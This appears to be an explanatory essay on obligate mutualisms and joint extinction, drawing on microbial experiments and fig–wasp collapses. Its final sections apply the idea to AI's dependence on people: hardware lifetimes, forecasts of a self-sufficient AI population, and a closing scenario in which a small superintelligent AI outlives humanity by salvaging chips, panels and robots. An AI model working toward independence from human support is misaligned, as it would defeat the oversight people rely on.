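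The stressed pairs declined by orders of magnitude, while unstressed pairs held steady. Ordinary *E. coli*, which makes both amino acids, did not decline towards extinction under the same stresses. Each mutant strain also avoided the pair's decline when grown alone with the amino acid it lacked, so each partner could tolerate conditions that the pair could not. One likely reason is that the pair grew more slowly even without stress, at 0.04 per hour against 0.07 for ordinary *E. coli*, and so was less able to replace the cells lost to dilution.

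Most of the cultures then recovered (37 of the 48 with salt and 41 of the 48 with p-nitrophenol), but none recovered as a pair. In every recovered culture, the strain that needed methionine had disappeared, and the strain that needed isoleucine had evolved another way to make it. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues found that the survivors had mostly not adapted to the particular stress, and that no longer needing a partner was enough for them to tolerate it.

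Partners can also evolve to depend on each other more. *Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how cross-feeding changes over time, describes a pair of *E. coli* strains that, after evolving together, grew better as a pair but worse alone, even when supplied with the missing amino acids. Such a pair may be safer while both partners are common but more vulnerable if one disappears.

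It is doubtful that a failing pair can evolve more generous cross-feeding. In *Population Dynamics Constrain the Cooperative Evolution of Cross-Feeding*, Bull and Harcombe (2009) modelled strains that grow more slowly in order to release more food for a partner. Releasing more food benefited these strains only at intermediate densities. In sparse cultures the extra food was too dilute to bring much benefit, and in crowded ones the partners competed with each other. The modelled partners could live alone, but dilution of the released food is also a problem for obligate partners.

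### Cheaters and rescue from outside

A pair can also collapse when a third strain consumes what one partner makes and supplies nothing in return. *Dispersal promotes stability and persistence of exploited yeast mutualisms* (Liu and Vidal, 2025) used four strains of adenine-making yeast and four of lysine-making yeast, and added a "cheater" to half of the 168 communities. The cheater consumed lysine without supplying adenine. It competed with the adenine makers and could eliminate them. When it did, the lysine makers starved without adenine, and the cheater lost its supply of lysine.

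For eight weeks, Liu and Vidal diluted every community tenfold every two days. In half of the communities, they rescued any strain close to extinction by adding cells of it from another community where it was thriving. They did this 653 times. Every community that received these cells survived, with or without a cheater. Of the 42 isolated communities with a cheater, about 80 per cent collapsed according to the results section, although the discussion implies 75 per cent.

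In the symmetric model, a small, steady flow of immigrants removes the threshold. Liu and Vidal's experiment broadly agrees, but it did not measure a threshold. Their additions were also closer to a conservation programme than to natural migration, because they chose which strain to add, when, and from which source, and added about a tenth of the average strain's density just after a dilution. As they acknowledge, their design cannot separate the effect of dispersal from that of deliberately topping up failing populations.

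### The missing test of the fold

Several experiments have shown that obligate pairs need a minimum starting density. No published experiment appears to have directly tested the fold, or hysteresis that ends in joint extinction, in two obligate partners. Such a test would worsen conditions for an established pair in small steps until both partners collapsed, then reverse the steps to see when, if ever, they recovered. Dai and colleagues located a fold in yeast cultures, but those cultures contained only one species.

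Hoek and colleagues partly measured a threshold, since their pair survived at low nutrient levels and died out at still lower ones. But they used separate cultures for each level and never restored the nutrients after a collapse. *A unifying framework for interpreting and predicting mutualistic systems* (2019) describes two *E. coli* strains that each prompted the other to make an antidote to a toxin. The researchers varied the amount of toxin and recorded whether the pair coexisted or collapsed. Every culture started at the same densities, so the experiment did not test whether both outcomes were possible under the same conditions.

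In the closest experiment on hysteresis, one of the two species could live alone at first. Khazaei, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic multistability and hysteresis in a model aerobe-anaerobe microbiome community*, grew two gut bacteria in a chemostat for 35 days with a constant supply of oxygen and dextran, a complex carbohydrate. *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron* can break dextran into sugars but cannot grow in oxygen. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* uses up oxygen but needs simpler food, such as glucose or the sugars that *Bacteroides* releases.

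With glucose at 0.25, 1 and 2 millimolar (mM), only *Klebsiella* survived. Khazaei and colleagues re-added *Bacteroides* three times, and it washed out each time. At 5 mM, *Klebsiella* consumed enough oxygen for *Bacteroides* to grow. The researchers then lowered the glucose to 2, 1, 0.25 and finally 0 mM, and both species persisted throughout. At 2 mM, for instance, the vessel could contain one species or both, depending on its history.

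This is real hysteresis caused by mutual help, but the other stable state was *Klebsiella* alone. Once the glucose was gone, *Klebsiella* depended entirely on *Bacteroides* for food, which made the two obligate partners, but the experiment ended before testing how large a loss they could survive. The main result comes from a single run, though a shorter pilot showed similar behaviour. The bacteria formed clumps at low glucose, which may have sheltered *Bacteroides* from oxygen and made the pair more persistent than food exchange alone would.

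More recent work has not filled the gap. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* (December 2025) reports hysteresis in small bioreactors, but attributes it to one species switching between two diets, one of which makes it compete with the other species. *Cross-feeding creates tipping points in microbiome diversity* (2025) finds sudden collapses in a model of many species, but leaves its prediction about removing populations to be tested. *Emergent phenotypic heterogeneity in synthetic cross-feeding consortia driven by heterogeneous metabolite distribution* (June 2026) still describes as theory the idea that a decline in one cooperating species makes the others decline.

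Evolution would make the missing test difficult. A slow approach to the fold gives the cells many generations in which to evolve, and they have evolved quickly in the known cases. In Shou and colleagues' yeast, the threshold fell a hundredfold in about 70 generations, and stressed *E. coli* pairs turned into single self-sufficient strains within about 80. To show that hysteresis had kept one pair from recovering, and that another had recovered without evolving, an experiment would have to finish before such changes occurred or check the strains' genes along the way.

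## Have such collapses happened in nature?

Most of the field evidence comes from accidents that removed one partner, because ecologists cannot experimentally worsen and then restore conditions for a whole forest. The best-documented cases involve fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them. Disasters in Florida in 1992 and Borneo in 1998 apparently wiped out local wasp populations, but most of the trees survived and most of the wasps came back.

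### Why a fig wasp needs another tree

A fig is a closed, urn-shaped flower head lined with tiny flowers. There are about 750 species of fig tree, and each usually has its own species of wasp. *Drought and the consequences of El Niño in Borneo* (Harrison, 2001) describes the cycle. A female wasp carrying pollen enters the fig through a narrow opening, pollinates the flowers and tries to lay eggs on them. A flower that receives an egg forms a gall, which feeds the larva, while a pollinated flower that the wasp misses produces a seed. Several weeks later the new wasps emerge and mate inside the fig, then the females collect pollen and leave to find another fig. Trees abort unpollinated figs, so a tree without wasps produces no seeds.

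Fig trees and their wasps cannot reproduce without each other, but their lifespans differ greatly. Most adult female wasps live for less than a day. McKey's *Population biology of figs* cites an estimate that most fig trees begin to reproduce at 10 to 20 years old and live for 100 years or more.

The wasps' short lives are a particular problem in monoecious species, where every fig produces both seeds and wasps. In most of these species, the figs on one tree develop together, while different trees flower at different times. Wasps leaving a tree must therefore reach another tree with receptive figs before they die. If there is no such tree, all the wasps from that crop are lost, however many there were.

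### How many trees the wasps need

The ecologist Judith Bronstein and colleagues made the first estimate, described by McKey, of how many trees a wasp population needs. They simulated *Ficus natalensis* using flowering records from Gabon and looked for the smallest number of trees that would let wasps establish themselves and persist for four years. The median over 100 runs was 95 trees, and the highest was 294.

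A simplified calculation shows why the number is so large. Trees of this species produce a crop about every 44 weeks. Suppose crops start at random and wasps leaving one tree can use any other tree that is receptive that week. Each other tree then has a 1 in 44 chance of being receptive, so with n trees in total, the chance that none of the others is receptive is (43/44)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of trees | Chance that wasps leaving a tree find no other tree receptive |
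|---|---|
| 20 | 65% |
| 45 | 36% |
| 95 | 12% |
| 294 | 0.1% |

One such failure does not end the wasp population, because trees that flowered at other times still have larvae developing inside their figs. The wasps die out only when all of these crops fail in turn. Every 44 extra trees cut the chance of failure by almost two-thirds, so the population's expected survival time almost triples. Kameyama, Harrison and Yamamura (1999) found this exponential increase in the simulations they report in *Persistence of a fig wasp population and evolution of dioecy in figs*.

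The minimum number of trees is therefore less sharp than the thresholds in the two-species equations, and it depends on how long the wasps must survive. In 1997, the ecologist Marie-Charlotte Anstett and other researchers used a much stricter standard than four years, a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. In their models, meeting it took between 170 and 2,000 trees, depending on how seasonal flowering was.

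Seasons matter because the wasps have to survive the leanest part of the year. If trees flower half as often in the dry season, the population needs about twice as many trees to keep the risk of failure in that season the same. If each tree stays receptive for two weeks instead of one, about half as many trees are enough. In *Critical population-size for fig wasp mutualism in a seasonal environment*, Anstett and colleagues (1995) found both effects in models based on the Gabon species. They also found that natural selection on individual trees favours longer receptivity only weakly or not at all, so evolution may do little to lower the minimum.

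Some wasps breed in figs without pollinating them, which can raise the critical number of trees. *Seasonal change in the structure of fig-wasp community* reports that these wasps develop mainly at the expense of the pollinators. It concludes that the partnership is more fragile in the dry season and that earlier estimates of the critical number may be too low.

All of these numbers come from models. Ecologists have not confirmed them by watching real stands lose their wasps as trees disappeared. Small wild populations may do better than the models imply. Research summarised on BIO5's *Judith Bronstein* page suggests that differences in flowering among trees of the same species may explain how figs and wasps persist in small populations and very seasonal places.

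### The 1998 drought in Borneo

Between January and April 1998, northern Borneo had a drought so severe that Harrison estimates it would normally occur less than once a century. Near Lambir Hills National Park in Sarawak, 30-day rainfall totals stayed below 10 millimetres for more than two months. Fig trees started no new figs for about two months, roughly twice the lifespan of fig wasps from egg to adult, so emerging wasps had nowhere to lay their eggs.

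The worst losses were in dioecious species, in which some trees produce only seeds and others only pollen and wasps. The wasps of every dioecious species observed died out locally. Harrison inferred this from the wasp-producing trees, which for a time held no pollinated figs and therefore no larvae. Since adult wasps live for about a day, even a short gap without larvae means the local population is gone.

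Having many trees did not help the wasps. Several of these fig species are very common in the secondary forest around the park, but the drought made them all stop flowering at the same time. The estimates above assume that trees flower more or less independently, which was not true here. Milder dry spells had already synchronised the *F. schwarzii* trees, so wasp numbers rose and crashed and pollination suffered.

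The trees began producing figs again after the rains returned, but most of the wasps were still missing. Harrison recorded when each species' pollinators reappeared.

| Fig species | Plants in sample | October 1998 | April 1999 | May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. fulva* | 49 | present | present | present |
| *F. schwarzii* | 52 | absent | present | present |
| *F. treubii* | 34 | absent | present | present |
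| *F. geocharis* | 12 | absent | absent | present |
| *F. punctata* | 7 | absent | absent | present |
| *F. stolonifera* | 12 | absent | absent | present |
| *F. megaleia* | 12 | absent | absent | uncertain |
| *F. cereicarpa* | 77 | absent | absent | absent |

Wasps probably came from places the drought had spared, such as southern Borneo or the wetter forest at Belalong in Brunei. The exception, *F. cereicarpa*, seems to grow only in northern Borneo, the region the drought affected most.

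In 1998, 15.7 per cent of 267 fig plants outside the burnt areas died, compared with the normal 6.3 per cent a year, although none of the sampled figs that begin life on other trees died. The drought killed the plants, while the loss of wasps affected only the next generation. At the normal death rate, a population would lose about 12 per cent of its adults in two years without any new trees.

Monoecious figs kept their wasps, or regained them quickly. In *F. benjamina*, for example, pollination was poor in the first crops after the drought, but wasps still reached at least 10 per cent of the figs in each crop. Harrison suggests that monoecious figs may tolerate drought better, and some may have kept flowering, because all those in the park begin life on other trees, where water is scarce. He also suggests that their wasps may travel far enough to have arrived from outside the drought area.

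The drought clearly shows that the wasps depend on the trees and that the trees depend on the wasps for seeds, but it is weaker evidence of a threshold for joint collapse. In the models of two obligate partners, a pair below its separatrix keeps declining after conditions improve, even if a few individuals arrive. At Lambir, immigrants seem to have re-established the wasp population, so enough trees must have remained to support it. The wasps disappeared because of a two-month gap in flowering, and their recovery was delayed because new wasps had to travel to the park.

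### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. Bronstein and Martine Hossaert-McKey studied its effects on *Ficus aurea*, a native fig, and its pollinator, the wasp *Pegoscapus jimenezi*. According to the abstract on the BIO5 page, the trees lost all their leaves and fruits and many branches, and the wasp presumably died out locally. Within five months, flowering and the number of wasps entering each fig had nearly returned to pre-storm levels.

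We can't be sure that the wasps came from outside the storm's path, since a few may have survived in damaged trees. Bronstein and Hossaert-McKey suggest that unusual features of the tree's flowering helped the wasps re-establish themselves, and that fig wasps may travel farther than biologists had thought. Harrison also presumes that the wasps flew in from outside.

A quick return to flowering would help any wasps that arrived. *Effects of climate change on a mutualistic coastal species* reports that after Typhoon Morakot struck southern Taiwan, every Mearns fig studied began producing figs along with its new leaves. The paper describes this as unusual, because most plants regrow leaves first and trees often bear no fruit in the months after a cyclone.

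Ackerman (1996) calls the recovery in Florida remarkably rapid but warns that other mutualisms may recover slowly if the two partners respond to a disturbance at different times.

The Florida wasps needed five months to recover, while several species in Borneo needed between one and two years. Part of the difference may be that a regional drought leaves fewer sources of immigrants nearby than a storm that damages a strip of coast. But the species also differed, and two disasters are too few to separate these causes.

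### Trees without wasps

People have planted figs in many places where their wasps do not live. McKey describes these trees as effectively sterile until a pollinator arrives, which is good evidence that they depend on the wasps. These plantings also test whether wasps can start a population from small numbers. Two Australian wasp species were introduced to the Hawaiian island of Oahu in 1921 and 1922. By 1933 they had reached Kauai, about 100 kilometres away, where their host trees were already growing, and had established themselves without further help.

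McKey explains that a few wasps are enough because females mate before they leave the fig, so they don't have to find a mate in a sparse population. The wasps also tolerate inbreeding unusually well. They are therefore unlikely to have an Allee threshold caused by a shortage of mates, but they do need enough trees.

Plants can persist for a long time in this sterile state if people propagate them. *Pollination of Ficus elastica* reports that the rubber fig, a common ornamental, is again reproducing sexually in Singapore, where the researchers identified its pollinator. The researchers had examined dozens of fig-bearing trees in towns in Malaysia, Thailand and the Chinese province of Yunnan without finding any that wasps had pollinated. People probably spread the species far beyond its natural range, which lies mainly in limestone areas.

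Wild figs have also colonised islands that had neither figs nor fig wasps. The 1883 eruption of Krakatau destroyed the island's vegetation, and the nearest large land masses, Java and Sumatra, are about 40 kilometres away. By 1919, 12 species of fig were growing on Krakatau, and a brief survey in 1921 found three species of fig wasp.

Biologists have sometimes overestimated how fragile such pairs are. The botanist C. G. G. J. van Steenis thought figs and then their wasps were very unlikely to have crossed the Pacific independently, so he took their presence on remote islands as evidence for lost land bridges. McKey notes that most biologists prefer the simpler explanation that both crossed the sea. Still, Hawaii, the Galápagos and Easter Island have no native figs, so some crossings may have been too difficult.

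### Rare plants and missing fungi

The fig cases concern a shortage of partners, but plants can also be too rare to attract pollinators. *The consequences of habitat fragmentation for plant–pollinator mutualisms* (Johnson 2007) lists fewer pollinator visits among the ways fragmentation disrupts pollination when it reduces plant populations.

Fewer visits alone do not show an Allee threshold, because plants that receive less pollen may still replace themselves, especially if they live for decades. Johnson also lists the loss of nesting sites as a cause. Fragmentation removes these sites, so plants and insects may become scarce together in a small patch of habitat. It would then be unclear which scarcity caused a decline in seeds.

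The evidence is weaker still for plants and the soil fungi that live on their roots. About 80 per cent of plant species have these fungi, which supply nutrients in exchange for sugars, according to *A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions* by Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare. The fungus usually cannot live without a plant. Farmers and restoration projects often add fungi to soil, but crop yields may rise, stay the same or fall, and it is hard to predict whether an added strain will establish itself.

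A threshold could explain some of these failures. In the model by Dulay and colleagues, a plant takes up nutrients faster when fungi are present but loses sugars to them. If the plant gains more than it loses, there can be two equilibria where both species survive. The lower one is unstable, so a fungus introduced in too small an amount dies out. This is more likely on poor soils, provided the fungus takes little from the plant. On rich soils the plant does well alone, and the threshold may disappear.

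The same model can produce cycles, in which a newly introduced fungus may become so rare that it dies out by chance. A failed introduction could therefore result from a threshold, a cycle, or an unsuitable soil or strain. Dulay and colleagues know of no study that has directly observed how these partnerships change over time. They also found no published measurements for two of the parameters that affect whether the model has a threshold.

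### How wild pairs escape

Models of two obligate partners usually leave out migration. Hale and colleagues, for example, did so in their pollination and seed-dispersal models to isolate the effects of the mutualism itself. In such a model, losing every wasp at Lambir would eventually have wiped out the trees too, although they might have stood for decades as an extinction debt.

Immigration and the trees' long lives together prevented this. In the earlier symmetric example, the two populations coexist at a density of 1.59 each, and the balanced threshold is 0.157. If population 2 disappears, population 1 shrinks at a per-capita rate of 0.25 + N₁ and falls to 0.157 in about 3.2 units of time. If population 1's births and deaths were 100 times slower, as a tree's are compared with a wasp's, the same fall would take about 320 units. A few members of population 2 that arrived well before then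 would multiply, because their partners would still be abundant, and both populations would recover.

Neither condition is enough alone. Without immigrants, population 1 dies out however slowly it declines, and immigrants that come too late find too few partners. The fig cases were very favourable because two years without wasps, though more than 20 wasp generations, is only a small fraction of a large fig tree's life. If the trees had been as short-lived as the wasps, a two-month interruption might have eliminated both.

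Substitute partners can make immigration unnecessary. The dwarf palm *Chamaerops humilis* grows in places prone to wildfires and has two similar pollinators, a weevil and a sap beetle, which respond differently to disturbance. Garcia (2018) concludes that the palm can keep reproducing when one beetle replaces the other. Even some fig trees may have changed partners. In Fiji, *F. obliqua* has a wasp from a different genus than biologists expected, and McKey reports a suggestion that the tree acquired it from a local fig.

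These cases show that an obligate pair can lose one partner from an area without losing both, but they may give too optimistic a picture. Ecologists can study a recovery as it happens, but a pair that vanished before anyone counted it leaves little evidence. The wild pairs that remain are also those that survived past disasters.

The rescue also depends on some places escaping the damage. Harrison thinks large, connected forests once preserved intact communities beside drought-hit areas, and doubts that today's small, isolated patches can recover as fully. Severe droughts have also become more frequent in parts of Borneo in recent decades, leaving wasps less time to return between them.

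*F. cereicarpa* had the least favourable combination of these conditions. It probably has a small range, its pollinator was still missing two years after the drought, and it is a pioneer, a tree that grows quickly on disturbed ground and tends to die young. Pioneer figs at Lambir died at about 8.5 per cent a year even before the drought. At that rate, the number of adults would halve in about eight years if no young trees replaced them. Harrison could not tell whether the wasp was extinct or had only been slow to spread.

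## Does today's AI depend on people as an obligate partner does?

Today's AI is an obligate partner by the definition used for ants and fungi, because without people the number of working AI systems would fall to zero. People generate the electricity that AI runs on, replace the parts that fail and make the chips. If people disappeared, the power would probably fail within days or weeks, while the chips could last for years. A future AI population might not need people, but forecasters disagree by decades about when that could happen.

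### Counting AI as a population

Here an individual is a fixed amount of computing hardware that runs one copy of a model. A birth occurs when a new or idle unit of hardware starts running a copy, and a death occurs when a unit fails or loses power. The partner is human capacity, meaning the labour, skill and industry available to power, repair and build AI systems.

Suppose 1,000 units are running, and in one year companies install 400 more while 90 fail. The per-capita growth rate is (400 − 90)/1,000, or 0.31 per year. If people vanished but the electricity stayed on, no new units would arrive and the rate would be −0.09, so this population is obligate.

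Each AI individual has to include its hardware. Software can copy itself in minutes, so counting only copies would show rapid growth without people until the idle chips ran out, and a population about to lose all its hardware would look facultative. The earlier sections counted ant colonies instead of ants for a similar reason.

Better software can raise the number of copies for a while. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that AI systems without people might start by shrinking their models so that more copies fit on the same chips, but she expects those gains to run out eventually. If 9 per cent of the hardware failed each year, the computing needed per copy would have to fall by 9 per cent a year to keep the number of copies level.

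AI fits the population models poorly in some respects. In the equations for ants and wasps, births are proportional to the number of parents, so a population of zero stays at zero. AI hardware does not produce more hardware. Companies build it because they expect customers, and they could build it again even if every unit had failed. Such rebuilding resembles immigration, which can remove a threshold in the earlier models. But companies could also stop building for commercial or political reasons while people were just as numerous and skilled, so the help AI receives depends on decisions as well as on human capacity.

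A switched-off AI system is also more like a dormant seed than a dead wasp. Its chips can restart, and its weights (the stored numbers that define the model) stay on disk, so it can run again, but only if someone restores the power.

A further objection is that a mutualism has to benefit both sides, and people disagree about whether AI systems have interests and so can benefit from anything. The population-level definition of mutualism avoids this problem because it concerns only growth rates. Biologists apply it to fungi without deciding whether fungi have interests. By this measure, AI gains a great deal from people. People's gains are harder to measure, because AI may make them richer or healthier without changing how fast the human population grows.

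### Power and cooling

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand continuously. Automatic controls do much of this work, so the power would not fail the moment people disappeared. But nobody would clear fallen lines, restart tripped power stations or keep them supplied with fuel, and each failure would put more strain on the rest of the grid.

The best official evidence on how much grids need their staff comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily Energy Insider's *NERC reports on industry's preparedness for the pandemic* reports that the body overseeing the reliability of the North American grid saw the fundamental risk as losing the staff critical to running and maintaining it. Electricity Forum's *Power industry may ask staff to live on site* describes how US utilities stockpiled beds, blankets and food so that essential workers could live at power plants and control centres. These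 plans show that the industry thought it could not do without certain people, but not how long a grid would last without them. No country has tested this by leaving a large grid unattended.

Data centres usually have diesel generators for power cuts, often with a day or two of fuel on site. They also need cooling, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the pumps or fans stop, the chips slow down and then switch off, typically within minutes. Even with the grid working, a leak or clogged filter could shut down part of a data centre if nobody fixed it.

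Records from a working system suggest that the equipment around the chips can matter more than the chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. Delta had eight system-wide outages in that time, none of them caused by GPU faults. Three came from the network, two from file storage, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

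### Repairs and spare parts

Individual GPUs failed, but engineers kept the effects small. Cui and colleagues found that each of Delta's GPU servers was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. In one incident, a fault in a control processor left a GPU unusable, and recovery took 23 hours because the server had to finish its other jobs before a reboot. In another, during the testing period, a GPU produced memory errors for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset.

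A reset is mostly a typed command, so an AI agent with the right access could do it, but replacing a part has to be done by hand. GPUs can repair some memory faults themselves by switching to spare rows of memory, but the spares are limited. Delta's engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to make the switch.

Failures are much more frequent in the largest clusters. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so 100,000 links would average one failure every 0.44 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar interval of about 30 minutes for GPU failures at current rates.

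These figures do not mean that chips are short-lived. Thousands of GPUs training a model together work in step, so one failure can stop them all even though the others still work. At the same failure rate, a job on 1,000 GPUs would run for about 44 hours between interruptions. Frequent failures would therefore hamper training large new models far more than running existing ones.

The time needed to replace parts strongly affects how much of a cluster is usable. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster with the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3. In the simulation, hardware accounts for 78 per cent of the failures and takes three or five days to replace, which may be optimistic for chips in high demand, according to the paper. If failures were three times as common, availability could drop to 80 per cent at the worst moments.

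The number of working machines in a cluster levels off when people return repaired machines to service as fast as others fail. Without people, that number keeps falling. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover GPU failures, but if nobody replaced parts, the spares would only postpone the decline.

### How long the chips would last

Estimates of chip lifetimes vary widely, partly because some concern market value. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that critics put the realistic life of AI chips at two or three years. In the same article, a financial analyst warns that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years, as faster ones replace them. For AI systems with no newer chips to switch to, physical failure would matter but obsolescence would not. The article cites a Meta study that found a failure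 rate of 9 per cent a year.

The blogger Sean Goedecke has collected evidence of longer lifespans for AI chips. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip made from 2020 to 2024. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster in which fewer than 20 per cent of the GPUs had failed in six years. Goedecke calls this evidence anecdotal and says hard data are difficult to get.

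Some clusters have much higher reported failure rates. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose developers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, partly by excluding machines that had failed before. The table shows how quickly the amount of working hardware would fall at each rate if the power stayed on and nobody repaired anything.

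| Evidence | Loss rate | Time until half is gone | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster (upper limit) | 3.6% a year | 19 years | 69% |
| Meta study | 9% a year | 7 years | 39% |
| BlueLM cluster, improved | 0.1% a day | 1.9 years | 3% |
| BlueLM cluster, early | 2% a day | 34 days | almost none |

The BlueLM rows are based on the assumption that the rate is the share of machines failing each day. They probably overstate the losses because they count every fault as permanent, and engineers can often return a faulty machine to service. The other two rows may understate failures in the tenth year, because old equipment tends to fail more often. Even so, most of the hardware in the first two rows would outlast an unattended grid by years.

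### Making new chips

Of these dependencies, chipmaking would take the longest to matter if it stopped, and it would probably be the hardest to restore. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a June 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is tacit. For example, thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

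The next table gives approximate times for each dependency. The figures for cooling and backup fuel are typical engineering values, and the one for the grid is an informal guess.

| What people supply | How soon its loss would stop AI |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes after a cooling system fails |
| Grid operation and fuel for power stations | Days to weeks, plus a day or two on backup generators |
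| Replacement parts | Months to years |
| New chips | Years, as existing chips fail |

If people vanished suddenly, the fastest failure would decide the outcome, and the loss of chipmaking would hardly matter. If human capacity shrank slowly, people could move workers to the power stations first, and slower losses such as chipmaking would become important.

### What self-sufficiency would require

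In January 2026, Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that she hoped would be clearer than "artificial general intelligence". She defined this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, such a population would have to maintain and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing for centuries, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, adapt to its own heat and pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra judged that AI clearly lacked the capabilities for this at the time.

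The definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. If AI could run every power station but people still did the work, and those people suddenly disappeared, there might be too few robots in place to keep the grid running. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers would save time and money by automating their own production. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

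In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. She argued that no major sector has reached it. Tractors greatly increase harvests, for instance, but without any human labour, farm output would fall to zero. Her definition of "AI production" includes chips, chip factories, power plants and the makers of chip-factory equipment.

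To stop being an obligate partner, AI would need to replace hardware without people at least as fast as it failed, and to keep doing so as the factories and robots wore out. Suppose that for every 100 working units, an industry running without people could build two new ones a year while nine failed. The birth rate would be above zero for the first time, but the growth rate would still be −0.07 a year and the population would die out.

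### When might AI stop needing people?

In January, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She repeated the ten-year forecast in the June debate. Lee put the chance within 20 years at under 10 per cent, and his median estimate was 50 years. He gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Much of their disagreement concerns robots. Lee thinks humanoid robots are far from matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra replied that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks the robots are not yet very useful mainly because of their "brains", although she acknowledged that experts disagree about whether their bodies are good enough. If she is right, better AI could quickly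 make existing robots much more useful.

Scale is a second problem. Lee expects that once a prototype has every physical ability a person has, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from production doubling every year. At that rate of growth, starting from 10,000 a year, the total would be about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth.

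Lee accepted that such a trend in production can be predictable, but said repair is a separate problem. In the example, factories would make about 5 million robots in the tenth year. If each lasted a decade, all 10 million built so far would still be working. If each broke down after a week and nobody repaired it, only about 100,000 would be working at any time. Robots are a population with a death rate, and a high one could keep their numbers small even if factories grew quickly.

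Lee bases much of his forecast on his reporting. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company he visited has since grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of cases about ten years ago, but improving on that took longer than people could predict. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do most of a job and have people do the rest, because a person who carries parts to a fixed robot is cheaper than a robot that walks.

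These examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when people design and sell them for profit. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI became much better at engineering, as Cotra forecasts. She expects AI to learn new physical tasks from textbooks and trial and error, and companies to train it on chip workers' tacit knowledge because automating their work would be profitable. Lee doubted that automation would speed up chip factories much, because he thought most of their routine tasks were probably automated already.

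Cotra also considers paths without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks this might eventually be possible but could take decades. Each would change their mind given the right evidence over the next few years. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots and how much of the chip and power industries runs without people. Lee would look most closely at how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair.

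### How many people does AI need now?

Cotra guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but neither offered a calculation. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many people it needs and track how that number changes. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that this would be difficult because the industries directly supporting AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Chip factories need thousands of components, and the people who make those components need food, housing and transport.

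The number of people AI needs could fall long before it reached zero. Cotra described a society in which AI directs people doing unskilled physical work through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee agreed that something like this might be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hoped people would refuse to take part.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people AI would need. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread around the world. Even if robots can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies something essential, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. He added that if only a thousand bodies were needed, AI would not need people at all, because it could use robots that broke down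 every week and keep replacing them.

### Could a small AI population start again from scrap?

A much smaller population of AI systems might survive the collapse of the AI industry. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes scenarios in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Readers of the post argued about whether such an AI could outlive humanity.

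The sceptical side argued that AI could not survive without people, because its chips and robots would depend on human industry. That side also claimed that the grid would collapse within days and that all power would be gone within two weeks. These figures came from two Reddit threads, one from a zombie-survival forum, so the precise times deserve little weight. The general point is sounder, since data centres do depend on a grid that people maintain.

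The reply was that a small system would not need the grid. If an AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist ran on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots, the robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres. Each new chip and panel would run another copy of the AI. The robots could also repair one another and build crude new robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years or more, and there may be hundreds of millions of usable chips. Many rooftop panels shut off when the grid fails, but a good engineer could rewire them with car batteries. The sceptic conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

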